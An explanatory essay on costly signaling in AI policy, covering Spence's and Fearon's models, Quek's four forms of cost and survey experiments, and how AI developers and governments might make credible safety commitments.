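# Four forms of costly signal in AI policy: tying hands, sinking costs, installment costs and reducible costs

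## Why a believable promise must cost something, and the four forms the cost can take

A costly signal is a statement or action whose cost, paid or risked, gives other people a reason to believe it. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how employers and buyers cope when job applicants and sellers know more than they do. Scholars of international relations then used it to explain how governments convince one another that they will fight or hold back. It matters for AI policy because companies and governments make promises about how they will develop AI, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether those promises are sincere.

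Suppose two AI developers promise, in the same words, to slow down if their models become dangerous. One would really slow down. The other plans to carry on whatever its tests show, because it expects its lead to be worth more than the embarrassment of breaking its promise. A government has to decide whether to rely on the promises or write a law. In signaling theory, the developers are senders, the government is the receiver, and a developer's type is what it privately wants or is willing to do, which the government needs to know but can't see from the announcements.

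### Private information and cheap talk

Asking the developers again would not help, because an insincere developer has every reason to give the same answer as a sincere one. The promise brings lighter regulation and easier hiring, and perhaps leads a rival to relax. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon described the same difficulty between states. He asked why rational governments ever fight when some bargain would leave both better off. Part of the answer is that each government has private information about its strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, so a government that is bluffing says the same things as one that is not.

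A statement that costs nothing to make or break is cheap talk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and treats private diplomatic assurances as the standard example of cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that communication can be more precise when the parties' interests are closer. A driver can believe a passenger who says to turn left, because both want to arrive. But the interests of the government and the insincere developer diverge when a model is both dangerous and valuable, which is the situation the promise is meant to cover.

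If sincere and insincere developers make the same promise, the result is a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the receiver learns nothing from the signal. In a separating equilibrium, the two types send different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart. To achieve this, the sincere developer needs to say or do something that the insincere one will not copy.

### Spence's condition

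Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when such a thing exists. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but can see how much education the applicant has. In Spence's example, members of Group I produce work worth 1 and members of Group II produce work worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a member of Group I *y*, in money and effort, and a member of Group II only *y*/2. The education adds nothing to anyone's productivity. The employer pays 2 to applicants who have at least some threshold amount, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains by stopping partway or by going beyond the threshold, so each applicant chooses between no education and exactly *y\**:

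- Group I stays away if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** > 1.
- Group II pays for the education if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means *y\** < 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employer is right to believe that educated applicants are the productive ones. Outside that range the signal fails. With a threshold of 0.5, Group I would net 1.5 by studying, so everyone studies and the employer learns nothing. At 2.5, even Group II would net only 0.75, so nobody studies.

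Signaling is informative only if it costs less for people who have the quality in question, which Spence calls the critical assumption. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would respond to the wage offer in the same way, however expensive the education was. Likewise, a signal from either of the two developers informs the government only if it is harder for the insincere one to send.

A large expense can therefore be a poor signal. Spence notes that a characteristic may work as a signal for some jobs and not for others, and the same is true of AI commitments. If a developer spends heavily on guarding its model weights, the files that hold a trained model, the government learns that the developer takes theft seriously. It learns little about whether the developer would slow down, because a company set on racing ahead has just as much reason to protect its weights.

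Signals can also be wasteful. Without signaling, Spence's employer would pay everyone the average product, 2 − *q*, where *q* is Group I's share of the population. With signaling, the more productive Group II nets 2 − *y\**/2, which is always below 1.5. So if Group I makes up half the population or less, even Group II would be better off without signaling. The case for costly signals is stronger in AI policy, since a government that trusts the wrong developer may lose far more than a wage, but a sincere developer still bears the cost only because others might be lying.

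Spence's model assumes that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling, so the cost of education takes the place of reputation. This assumption fits AI badly because large AI developers and governments make promises repeatedly to much the same audience. For them, the loss of reputation from breaking a promise can itself be the cost.

### Informing the receiver and changing the sender's incentives

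A cost can make a promise believable by revealing what type the sender already is or by changing what the sender will later want to do. Patell and Guest call the first conveying information and the second shaping the choice space. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the difference matters.

Suppose credibility is worth 10 to both the sincere developer and the insincere one. If each can gain it by donating 3 to a safety charity when it makes its promise, both will donate, because both come out 7 ahead. The government therefore can't use the donation to judge which developer is sincere. It could do so only if the sincere developer valued credibility more or found the money easier to give up.

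A penalty that falls only on a developer that breaks its promise could replace the donation. Suppose the insincere developer gains 20 by ignoring a danger. If the penalty is 5, it does best to promise and then break its word, which yields 25 (10 + 20 − 5), compared with 20 for promising nothing and 10 for promising and complying. If the penalty is 12, breaking the promise yields only 18, so the insincere developer does better to promise nothing, and the government can tell it apart from a sincere one.

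Suppose the penalty is still 12 but ignoring the danger is worth only 8. Breaking the promise now yields 6, silence 8 and compliance 10, so the insincere developer promises and complies. The government still cannot tell the sincere developer from the insincere one, but it no longer needs to, because both keep the promise.

International relations scholars often confused commitment with signaling, and Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating them. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), a leader who ties hands creates a cost to bear later if the leader does not follow through, while a leader who sinks costs incurs them at the outset, for example by mobilizing troops. Tying hands changes the later choice between fighting and giving way, whereas a pure sunk cost leaves that choice unchanged and can persuade only by revealing something about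 whoever incurred it. The idea of tying one's own hands predates Fearon's model. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who took up the problem in the 1950s, when the United States needed other countries to believe that it would go to war for distant interests.

At an AI company, information about the sender's type can go out of date because the board may replace a sincere chief executive, but a penalty written into a contract still applies to the successor.

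### Threats and assurances

Most of this theory developed around threats, in which the sender promises to act if challenged and the receiver doubts that it has the nerve. An assurance is a promise to hold back, which the receiver doubts because the sender may be tempted to break it. Both developers in the example are giving assurances, as is a state that promises not to exploit a lead in AI.

The definitions also apply to promises of restraint, once one asks which action would break the sender's word. For Fearon, tying hands makes it costly to back down from a fight. Patell and Guest apply the idea to restraint, so the cost falls on a state that attacks the interests it promised to respect. Going to war fulfills a threat but violates an assurance, so a signal that makes war less costly to wage supports only the threat.

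### Two questions, four forms

Fearon's two forms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on the sender's later conduct. The sender incurs a sunk cost when it sends the signal, whether or not it later keeps its word. With tied hands, the sender incurs the cost later, and only if it breaks its word. The political scientist Kai Quek noticed that timing and dependence on conduct can vary separately, which leaves two other combinations. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds these as installment costs and reducible costs, and tests all four forms in survey experiments.

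| When does the cost arise? | The same whether or not the sender keeps its word | Depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the signal | Sinking costs | Reducible costs |
| Later | Installment costs | Tying hands |

The education in Spence's model is a **sunk cost** because the graduate can't recover the fees or the years of study, whatever they do next.

A warranty is a case of **tying hands**, because the seller pays only if the product fails to live up to the promise. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* explains that buyers can infer quality from a warranty because bad products break more often, so a warranty costs more to a company that sells them. This difference in cost satisfies Spence's condition.

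Someone who takes a job in a new city and signs a two-year lease they can't break accepts **installment costs**, because they must pay rent every month even if they quit the job. An employer who hears about the lease has some reason to think the new recruit means to stay.

A tenant's deposit is a **reducible cost**. The tenant pays it on the first day and gets it back if they look after the flat as promised. Quek's own examples include an undergraduate who takes graduate courses early to show they are serious about doing a PhD, and a person who packs their bags before threatening to move out after a quarrel. The effort of packing is wasted only if the person stays, since they would have to pack anyway to move out.

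Deposits and warranties both leave the sender worse off if it breaks its word, but they differ in who holds the money in the meantime. The tenant has already paid and must earn the refund, whereas the seller has paid nothing and someone must make it honor the warranty. The appendices to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* show a further difference for threats. A state that ties its hands incurs no cost if nobody challenges it, whereas a state that has already incurred a fully recoverable cost can recover it only by fighting, and so loses it if nobody challenges it. This problem doesn't arise with assurances, because the sender can recover its costs by continuing to hold back, without waiting for a challenge.

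In Quek's definition, the sender offsets a reducible cost through its own conduct, so what a rival does is irrelevant. Suppose a developer slows down and loses customers, but loses fewer of them because its competitors slow down too. Its loss is smaller because of what its competitors did, not because it kept its word. A promise of that kind is a matching commitment, which takes effect or becomes easier to keep only if rivals do the same, and it does not belong in the reducible-cost category.

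### Real signals mix the forms

The four forms are ideal types, and most real signals fall into more than one. Quek's main illustration is an American nuclear base in an allied country, which signals that the United States would defend that country. Building the base is a sunk cost. Maintaining it is a large installment cost. Quek estimates about $260 million a year for a single base, while the special facilities for storing the weapons at existing local airbases cost $384 million in total. The risk of an accident or of losing control of a weapon also recurs for as long as the base is open.

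The form of a signal's cost also depends on when the receiver looks. When Washington announces a base, the whole expense lies ahead. Once the concrete has set, that part of the expense is sunk. A developer that announces a five-year safety budget also has the whole expense ahead of it, with the added difficulty that it can stop paying. Quek observes that such installments may need tied hands to back them up, for instance a contract that penalizes the sender for stopping.

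A single commitment can combine several kinds of cost, so it helps to separate them before judging it. For example, a developer might build a laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities, hire permanent staff and publicly promise to act on the results. The building is a sunk cost, and the salaries are installment costs. The promise ties the developer's hands to the extent that customers, employees or regulators would punish a breach. Only the promise bears directly on whether the developer will slow down if the test results are bad.

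### How the forms map onto AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, was the first systematic attempt to sort AI commitments in this way. Published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, it applies Quek's four forms to military AI, to governments' efforts to build democratic values into AI, and to companies' releases of large language models. It assigns its examples to the four forms as follows.

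| Form | AI examples in *Decoding Intentions* |
|---|---|
| Tying hands | A government's unilateral statements of AI policy; votes in multilateral bodies; public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sinking costs | Licensing and registration requirements for algorithms; large investments in testing infrastructure, such as testbeds |
| Installment costs | Sustained verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers |
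| Reducible costs | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can better understand; commitments to help develop AI investment standards; alternative design principles for AI systems |

Several of these classifications are debatable. A licensing requirement may be a sunk cost for a company that pays once, but it looks more like an installment cost if the company must renew the license every year. When a government imposes the requirement, it is also unclear who is sending the signal, since the government makes the rule and companies bear most of the expense. Chip accounting is an installment cost because it takes money to run, but it may also help tie hands by exposing a broken promise.

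Interpretability research may well repay a developer by giving it a better product. But the expense counts as reducible in Quek's sense only if the repayment depends on the developer keeping some promise, and an insincere developer could sell the better product too. The public commitments in the top row tie a sender's hands only if somebody would penalize the sender for breaking them.

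## How tied hands and sunk costs expose a bluff: Fearon's model

Spence's employer only has to set a wage, but a government that receives a threat has to decide whether to test it, and a wrong guess may start a war. Fearon modeled that decision as a short game and solved it once for sunk costs and once for tied hands. The game concerns a threat to fight, but it can be adapted to cover a promise of restraint.

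### The moves and the payoffs

A defender holds some good, such as a piece of territory, and a challenger wants it. The defender is the sender and the challenger is the receiver. As Quek restates the game, it runs as follows:

1. Each side privately learns how much the good is worth to it. The defender's value is *v*.
2. The defender chooses a signal of size *m*, which can be zero, and the challenger sees it.
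3. The challenger either leaves the defender alone, which ends the game, or challenges.
4. If a challenge comes, the defender fights or backs down and loses the good.

In a war the defender wins with probability *p* and pays *c* whether it wins or loses. Its payoffs are:

| Outcome | *m* is a sunk cost | *m* is owed only on backing down |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | *v* − *m* | *v* |
| Challenge, defender backs down | −*m* | −*m* |
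| Challenge, defender fights | *pv* − *c* − *m* | *pv* − *c* |

The challenger wants to know what the defender would do at step 4. If *m* is sunk, it cancels out and the defender fights only if *pv* − *c* > 0, or *v* > *c*/*p*. If the defender loses *m* only by backing down, it fights if *pv* − *c* > −*m*, or *v* > (*c* − *m*)/*p*. A larger *m* lowers this threshold, so a defender that would have backed down may fight instead.

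### A worked example

In an invented example, the good is worth 100 to a resolved defender and 30 to an unresolved one, the chance of winning is 0.5, and fighting costs 20. Fighting yields 30 to the resolved defender (0.5 × 100 − 20) and −5 to the unresolved one (0.5 × 30 − 20). The payoff from fighting is positive only if the good is worth more than *c*/*p*, which is 40.

Suppose for now that the challenger always challenges a defender that sends no signal and never challenges one whose signal it believes. A resolved defender that stays silent then has to fight and gets 30, while an unresolved one backs down and gets 0.

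If the resolved defender sinks a cost *m* and the challenger believes the signal, the defender gets 100 − *m*, which beats 30 as long as *m* is below 70. An unresolved defender who sent the same signal and was believed would get 30 − *m*, which is worse than 0 once *m* is above 30. Any *m* between 30 and 70 therefore separates the two types. Unlike education in Spence's model, the signal costs both types the same. It separates them because the resolved defender gains 70 from being believed, before subtracting *m*, while the unresolved defender gains only 30.

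With tied hands, by contrast, an unresolved defender that has staked 3 on standing firm still backs down, because losing 3 is better than losing 5 by fighting. If the stake *m* is above 5, it fights. The challenger still can't tell which type it faces, but it stays away because either type would fight. Neither defender loses its stake, and one keeps a good worth 100 while the other keeps a good worth 30.

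Tying hands also has a downside, because the challenger's value for the good is private too, and some challengers want it so much that they would rather fight than go without. Suppose one challenger in five is like this and will challenge even a defender that is certain to fight. Suppose also that half of all defenders are resolved.

A sunk cost of 24 is now enough to keep the unresolved defender out, since a signal would let it keep the good only 80% of the time and 0.8 × 30 is 24. The resolved defender pays the 24, keeps the good 80% of the time and fights otherwise, for an expected payoff of 62 (80 + 6 − 24). If the defenders can tie their hands instead, with *m* at 10, both do so:

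| | Sinking costs (*m* = 24) | Tying hands (*m* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved defender's expected payoff | 62 | 86 |
| Unresolved defender's expected payoff | 0 (stays silent) | 23 |
| Average over both | 31 | 54.5 |
| Chance of war | 10% | 20% |

### Why nobody bluffs

In Fearon's model, a leader bluffs by incurring or creating a cost and then failing to respond to a challenge. His first result is that leaders never bluff in equilibrium, whether they tie their hands or sink costs.

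With tied hands, suppose both defenders stake only 3. Some challengers who would never take on a committed defender will now issue a challenge, because half the defenders would back down. The resolved defender can deter them by staking 10. It loses nothing by raising the stake, because it doesn't intend to back down. A stake of 3 then shows that a defender wants to be able to back down.

A stake of 10 may still be too small to keep out defenders who barely care about the good. A defender that values it at 4 gains on average by staking 10 and folding if tested, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. So the resolved defender stakes 20, again at no loss to itself. The low-value defender would now lose on average whether it folded or fought, so it stays silent. Tying hands therefore conveys some information, because a defender that won't do it probably doesn't want the good very much.

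The argument takes longer for sunk costs, because equilibria with bluffing do exist. Suppose resolved and unresolved defenders both spend 5. Challengers know that half of defenders would fold, and they challenge half the time. The unresolved defender gets 10 on average and the resolved one 60, and neither would do better by spending nothing. If a defender unexpectedly spends 20, and this deters all but the most determined fifth of challengers, a resolved defender's payoff would rise from 60 to 66, while an unresolved defender's would fall from 10 to 4. Only a resolved defender could gain from the extra spending, so the challenger should conclude that it faces one.

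Game theorists call this rule the Intuitive Criterion, and it eliminates the bluffing equilibrium. Once resolved defenders spend 20, anyone still spending 5 must be unresolved and will always be challenged. Unresolved defenders would then rather spend 20 too, so resolved defenders spend more, until at 24 unresolved defenders no longer gain by copying them.

In *Military Threats*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev points out a gap in this argument. The bidding eliminates bluffs only if some defenders value the good highly enough to outbid everyone who would back down. If no defender values it that highly, some bluffing survives, though less than when threats are costless.

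A cost that is too low to stop bluffing may still reduce the chance of war. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) analyzes a game in which a state that makes a demand gets 10 if its opponent gives in and −10 if it has to back down. If sending the threat costs a weak state 11, it makes no threat, because it would end up worse off even if its opponent were certain to give in. If the threat costs 7, the weak state bluffs exactly as often as when threats are free. But its opponent now resists only 3 times in 20, compared with half the time when threats are free, because any more resistance would stop the weak state from bluffing at all. The chance of war falls by the same proportion, to less than a third of its level when threats are free. Bluffing persists here because the cost of the threat is fixed, so a tough state can't distinguish itself from a weak one by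 taking on a higher cost.

### Why half-hearted signals can reveal weakness

In Fearon's model, a defender sends either one particular signal or none, rather than a signal in proportion to its resolve. He calls this pattern "all or nothing". It arises because the challenger only needs to know whether the defender would fight, not its exact valuation. In the example, the defender must spend 24 to convince the challenger. A defender that spends only 12 wastes it, because a resolved defender would have found it worthwhile to spend the other 12, so the challenger treats this one as it would a silent one. Spending 40 would waste the extra 16, since the challenger is already convinced at 24.

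A half measure is even stronger evidence of a bluff when leaders tie their hands than when they sink costs. A leader who says that an attack "could have consequences" has kept a way to back down, which a resolved leader could give up without losing anything. Fearon suggests that this helps explain why leaders in many crises seem to compete in creating domestic audience costs.

By the same reasoning, a developer's vague promise to pause "where appropriate" would count against the developer, often unfairly. Fearon's defender knows how much the good is worth to it and how much war would harm it, while a developer that hedges may not yet know what its future models will be able to do. Governments hedge too. Slantchev cites earlier studies of crises in which leaders nearly always tried to keep their freedom of choice, even when giving it up would have strengthened their position. Fearon himself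 considers the persistence of bluffing in real crises a puzzle that his model creates.

### Why tied hands pay better and risk more wars

Fearon's second result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. In the example, the resolved defender gains because it no longer spends 24 to prove its resolve, and the unresolved defender gains because it can now make a threat that would not have been credible before.

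The extra wars come from that second group. Determined challengers, one in five here, challenge a committed defender in either version of the game. When costs are sunk, only resolved defenders resist them, and war breaks out in 10% of cases. When hands are tied, every defender resists. The gap is wider with a full range of defenders instead of two types. Only those who value the good at more than 40 would sink costs to defend it, but anyone who values it at more than about 4.4 would tie their hands.

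This ranking is from the sender's point of view. When an unresolved defender ties its hands, a challenger that could otherwise have taken the good without a fight is worse off, and so is anyone else the additional wars would hurt.

Tying hands also works only if the leader can create a large enough penalty for backing down. In the example, a penalty of 5 is enough to commit the unresolved defender. If war cost 200 instead of 20, fighting would yield −185, and the leader would have to arrange a punishment worse than that for backing down. Fearon acknowledges that this is a demanding assumption. Slantchev calls it "heroic" when the punishment is an injury to something as vague as national honor and war would destroy lives and property. He also notes that scholars have had limited success explaining why citizens would punish a leader for avoiding a war.

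### When one action does both: Slantchev's model of mobilization

Fearon's example of a sunk cost, mobilizing troops, is awkward because mobilization also makes victory more likely. Slantchev (2005) raises this objection in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, arguing that mobilization therefore changes the choice between fighting and backing down. Suppose the unresolved defender in the example mobilizes and its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Fighting is now worth 0.7 × 30 − 20 = 1, so the defender would rather fight than back down. The money is spent whether or not the defender fights, but mobilization has also tied the defender's hands by making war more attractive, where an audience cost would do so by making retreat worse.

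Because of this effect, pure sunk costs are hard to find. Slantchev suggests that military exercises far from any likely war zone might qualify. Spending on AI can have the same double effect. A government that builds a huge computing cluster to show that it will match a rival also makes racing more attractive to itself.

Fearon noticed the problem in a footnote and guessed that his no-bluffing result would survive it. Slantchev built a model to test that guess. In the model, one state holds a territory that another state, the claimant, may want. Both know how much the holder values the territory, but only the claimant knows its own value, which lies between 0 and 1. The holder mobilizes first. The claimant sees this and either accepts the status quo or mobilizes too. If the claimant mobilizes, the holder can concede, attack or stand firm. If the holder stands firm, the claimant must attack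 or back down. Each side pays for its forces as soon as it mobilizes, and its chance of winning a war is roughly its share of the total forces.

Slantchev works out two cases in which the territory is worth 0.6 to the holder and war costs the holder 0.2. In one of them, war is expensive for the claimant, at 0.35, and the holder mobilizes only 0.07. A claimant that values the territory at less than 0.33 doesn't challenge the holder. Any other claimant mobilizes 0.33, and the holder concedes. Claimants with values between 0.33 and 0.42, about 13% of those that mobilize, are bluffing, since they would have backed down if the holder had stood firm. The holder concedes anyway because the other 87% would fight, and because the claimant's army has made war less attractive to the holder. The holder could have deterred every bluffer by mobilizing about 0.28 at the start, but that would have cost more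 than it was worth.

Fearon's guess was wrong because strengthening a military signal costs money. His resolved leader can raise an audience cost without limit because it never expects to incur it. A resolved claimant has to pay for every extra division, so it stops at the level that makes the holder concede, and less resolved claimants can sometimes afford that level too. The other side can also respond by raising its own army, which lowers the first side's chance of winning and can untie its hands. By contrast, Slantchev argues that an opponent can do very little to stop a leader from creating audience costs.

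In the other case war costs the claimant only 0.01, so the holder takes the threat more seriously and mobilizes 0.25. What happens next depends on the claimant's value:

| Claimant's value | What the claimant does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | Doesn't mobilize | Holder keeps the territory |
| 0.36 to 0.55 | Mobilizes just enough to fight well | War |
| Above 0.55 | Mobilizes 0.50 | Holder concedes |

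No claimant bluffs here, because a bluff would require an army of 0.50. The chance of war is 19%, or 30% once the claimant has mobilized. Wars are fought by claimants in the middle, who care enough to fight but not enough to pay for an army so large that the holder gives in. This contradicts a common finding in models that treat military strength as fixed, that a sender who expects more from a war gets a better deal but runs a greater risk of fighting. It also means that peace can require bigger armies than war does.

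In this model, a perfectly credible commitment doesn't prevent war if the other side has made one too. When war breaks out, the size of the claimant's army has revealed exactly how much it values the territory, and each side knows that the other will fight. Suppose the claimant values the territory at 0.5. If the holder had known this at the outset, it would have mobilized about 0.37 and the claimant would have given way. Because the holder doesn't know, it mobilizes 0.25, which is enough to make standing firm better for it than conceding but too little to make the claimant back down.

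Slantchev also concludes that autocracies may be able to signal their resolve as well as democracies can, since a government that can commit itself by mobilizing doesn't need voters who will punish it for backing down. His results cast doubt on how far Fearon's ranking of the two signals applies to real military spending. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a doctoral dissertation on crisis bargaining, finds that a sunk investment such as mobilization can be a better choice than tying hands. Mobilization, unlike a public pledge, gives the state an army ready to fight if deterrence fails.

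## Which forms of cost people believe: experiments and past crises

The receivers in Fearon's and Slantchev's models work out exactly which senders would find a signal worth its cost, but real officials and voters may not. Political scientists have therefore used surveys, games with real payoffs and the record of past crises to test which costs people find convincing.

### Quek's test of the four forms

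Quek recruited 1,707 American adults in December 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Every participant read that Country X was threatening to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek gave the countries no real names, history or stated military strength so that people would react to the cost alone. Each participant then read a plain-language description of one of the four forms of cost.

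The cost was 0, 2 or 10, on a scale running from "costless" to "extremely costly". This made twelve groups of roughly 140 people. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out its threat if Z stayed put, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

| Form | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
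| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

A cost of 10 made the threat significantly more credible than a cost of 0 for sinking costs (p < 0.001), tying hands (p = 0.035) and reducible costs (p < 0.001). For installment costs, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). An installment cost of 10 did make the threat more credible than a cost of 2, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.040). Quek made twelve such comparisons, so there was a good chance of at least one result below 0.05 even if cost had no effect. Quek concludes that all four forms can improve credibility when costs are high, but the evidence that installment costs do so is weak. Quek also suggests that people discount future costs.

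Reducible costs were the only form that helped at the low level, where a cost of 2 raised the rating by almost a point (p < 0.001). In the other three experiments, the average rating fell slightly as the cost rose from 0 to 2. Quek takes this as support for Fearon's idea that a half-hearted signal reveals weak resolve, and participants did know from the scale that X could have accepted a much higher cost. But none of the three falls was statistically significant, so the data show that small costs didn't help in those experiments, but not that they did harm.

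### Whether reducible costs work best

Reducible costs produced the steepest rise in the table, but they also started from the lowest rating, so the rise doesn't show that they are the most convincing form. At a cost of 10, they scored 4.95 and tying hands scored 4.91, a negligible difference. At a cost of 2, tying hands scored slightly higher.

The ratings at zero cost are the bigger problem. A zero-cost threat is the same in all four experiments, since X bears no cost whether it fights or gives up, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Quek assigned people to the experiments at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording. This gap of 1.34 points is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10 in three of the four experiments.

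The wording of the experiments may explain this pattern. In the two with the lowest starting points, participants read that X "has paid a cost of 0", which may have sounded as if X had done nothing to back up its threat. In the other two, they read that X "will pay" a cost of 0, which at least suggests that X will do something. If so, sinking costs and reducible costs rose more steeply partly because their zero-cost versions sounded unusually weak.

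Theory also gives little reason to expect a gap in credibility between reducible costs and tied hands in this design. Quek made the reducible cost fully recoverable, so a country that broke its word ended up 10 worse off than one that kept it, as with tied hands. The two forms differ when nobody challenges the sender, but participants had to assume that Z refused to withdraw. With equal stakes, the two forms should be equally credible, and at costs of 2 and 10 they nearly were.

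These problems don't undo the result within the reducible-cost experiment, where only the numbers changed and the wording stayed the same. People respond to a cost that the sender can win back, even a small one. Quek conjectures that the prospect of recovering a loss is easy to grasp and makes follow-through seem natural. But the experiments can't support a ranking of the four forms. Participants also had no information about how much X valued the territory or what a war would cost it, so they couldn't have worked out whether a cost of 10 would deter a bluffer.

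### Costs that receivers overlook

In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) had participants play a deterrence game, some online and some in a laboratory at MIT. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink a cost, as the theory predicts. But receivers were no more likely to give way to a sender who had paid than to one who hadn't.

The sunk cost in these games was 2, on the same 0-to-10 scale as the later survey. Quek had chosen the payoffs so that the only equilibrium was a separating one, in which receivers believe threats backed by the payment and ignore free ones. Yet free threats deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory.

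Taken with the survey, this suggests that people judge a cost by how big it looks, when they should ask whether a bluffer would have accepted it. A government that judged AI developers this way would ignore a modest cost that only a sincere developer would accept, and be impressed by a large one that any developer would accept. However, the games didn't include a high sunk cost, so a bigger payment might have closed the gap between what senders expected and what receivers did.

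Most of these participants were students or ordinary members of the public, and people who make such judgments for a living might do better. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both the leaders and the public saw a country as more resolved when it sank costs or tied its hands. Among the leaders, belief in the signals varied a great deal with their general outlook on foreign policy. Their military or political experience made no such difference.

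That variation conflicts with a common assumption in the models, that everyone in the audience reads a signal the same way. A cost chosen to convince one minister might not convince a more skeptical successor after a cabinet reshuffle.

To study how much weight signals carry beside other evidence, the same three political scientists varied many features of a dispute at once in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo 2019). They found that Americans paid attention to signals but also to military capabilities, the stakes and past behavior. A group of elite decision makers interpreted costly signals much as the public did. This similarity makes it harder to dismiss Quek's survey because of who answered it, at least for sinking costs and tying hands.

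### Alliances, nuclear bases and tripwires

Experiments can isolate one kind of cost, but participants risk little or nothing by answering wrongly. In historical tests the decisions were real, but several kinds of cost usually came together, and governments chose where to send their signals.

In *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) tested Quek's example of sunk and installment costs, an American nuclear base, against the historical record. They identified 23 publicly known deployments of nuclear weapons to foreign countries between 1945 and 2000, and found that hosting the weapons made no difference to a country's risk of attack. But an alliance with a nuclear state was one of the best ways to deter attackers, and far more effective than an ordinary alliance. They conclude that words can be as effective as actions.

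A public alliance ties hands because an ally that stands aside loses its reputation, so the result seems to favor tied hands over sunk costs. There are at least two reasons for caution. Nuclear states may have sent weapons to the allies they thought most exposed, and those allies could have faced an average risk of attack even if the weapons reduced it. An attacker may also have believed the alliance already, in which case the base would have added expense without adding credibility. Fearon's model predicts this kind of waste when a sender spends more than it needs to. The comparison between nuclear and ordinary alliances is also confounded, because a nuclear ally brings its arsenal as well as its promise.

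Small troop deployments are another supposed way of tying hands. A few hundred soldiers can't stop an invasion, but the theory behind such a "tripwire" force is that their deaths would oblige their government to join the war. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) argues that these forces don't deter. It cites Korea, where the North chose not to attack in 1949, when the United States had substantial forces in the South, but invaded in 1950, when only a small tripwire force remained. It also argues that a sufficient British force in Belgium before July 1914 would have deterred Germany and prevented the First World War.

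The Korean comparison fits Slantchev's point that troops can deter by changing who would win as well as by showing resolve. But it compares only two years, and in 1949 the Soviet Union also tested its first nuclear weapon and the Communists won in China. The Belgian argument is a weak test because it concerns a deployment that never happened.

### Whether audience costs exist

The best-known mechanism for tying hands is the audience cost, the penalty that voters and others impose on a leader who backs down from a public threat. One of Fearon's motivating examples was John F. Kennedy's televised speech announcing the blockade of Cuba in October 1962. By going public, Kennedy raised the penalty he would face for retreating, so the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev should have concluded that Kennedy would not retreat.

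Researchers who looked for this mechanism in past crises mostly failed to find it. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises in a 2012 article. According to *Audience costs*, a set of course notes on the debate, he chose crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war, and asked whether the adversary understood that a democratic leader would find it hard to back down. Quek quotes him as saying that it was hard to identify any case in which the mechanism "played much of a role at all".

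The Cuban missile crisis is a poor example of audience costs. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, cite Trachtenberg's finding that Khrushchev gave little serious thought to American domestic politics. They also cite Snyder and Borghard's view that his behavior showed no understanding of Kennedy's audience costs.

Quek points to other evidence that may have moved Khrushchev. Just before he wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a peaceful settlement, he received three pieces of intelligence:

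- American forces had gone to DEFCON 2, a very high state of alert.
- An American journalist had let slip to Soviet agents that an intervention in Cuba was close.
- American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties.

Quek counts the hospital order as a reducible cost, because the preparations would make a war less costly. Kennedy's evacuation of military families from the base at Guantanamo belongs in the same category. This evidence is suggestive, but the three reports arrived together, so no one can say how much the hospitals mattered compared with the alert.

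In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) defends audience costs against Trachtenberg's criticism. He argues that in several of Trachtenberg's cases both sides had already ruled out force, so nobody should expect audience costs to appear. He also objects that Trachtenberg ignored how the theory had developed since Fearon proposed it in 1994, and he finds the evidence in many of the cases unpersuasive.

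Takei and colleagues give the other reply, which concerns selection. If an opponent expects a government to face high audience costs, it will tend to concede before a crisis begins. Historians are then left mostly with crises in which audience costs were low, so the absence of these costs from the record proves little. The point about method is fair, but it assumes that opponents notice audience costs in advance, which the historians doubt. Reiter's argument that leaders avoid binding themselves offers a simpler explanation for the thin record, since a leader who makes no binding threats can't face audience costs for breaking them.

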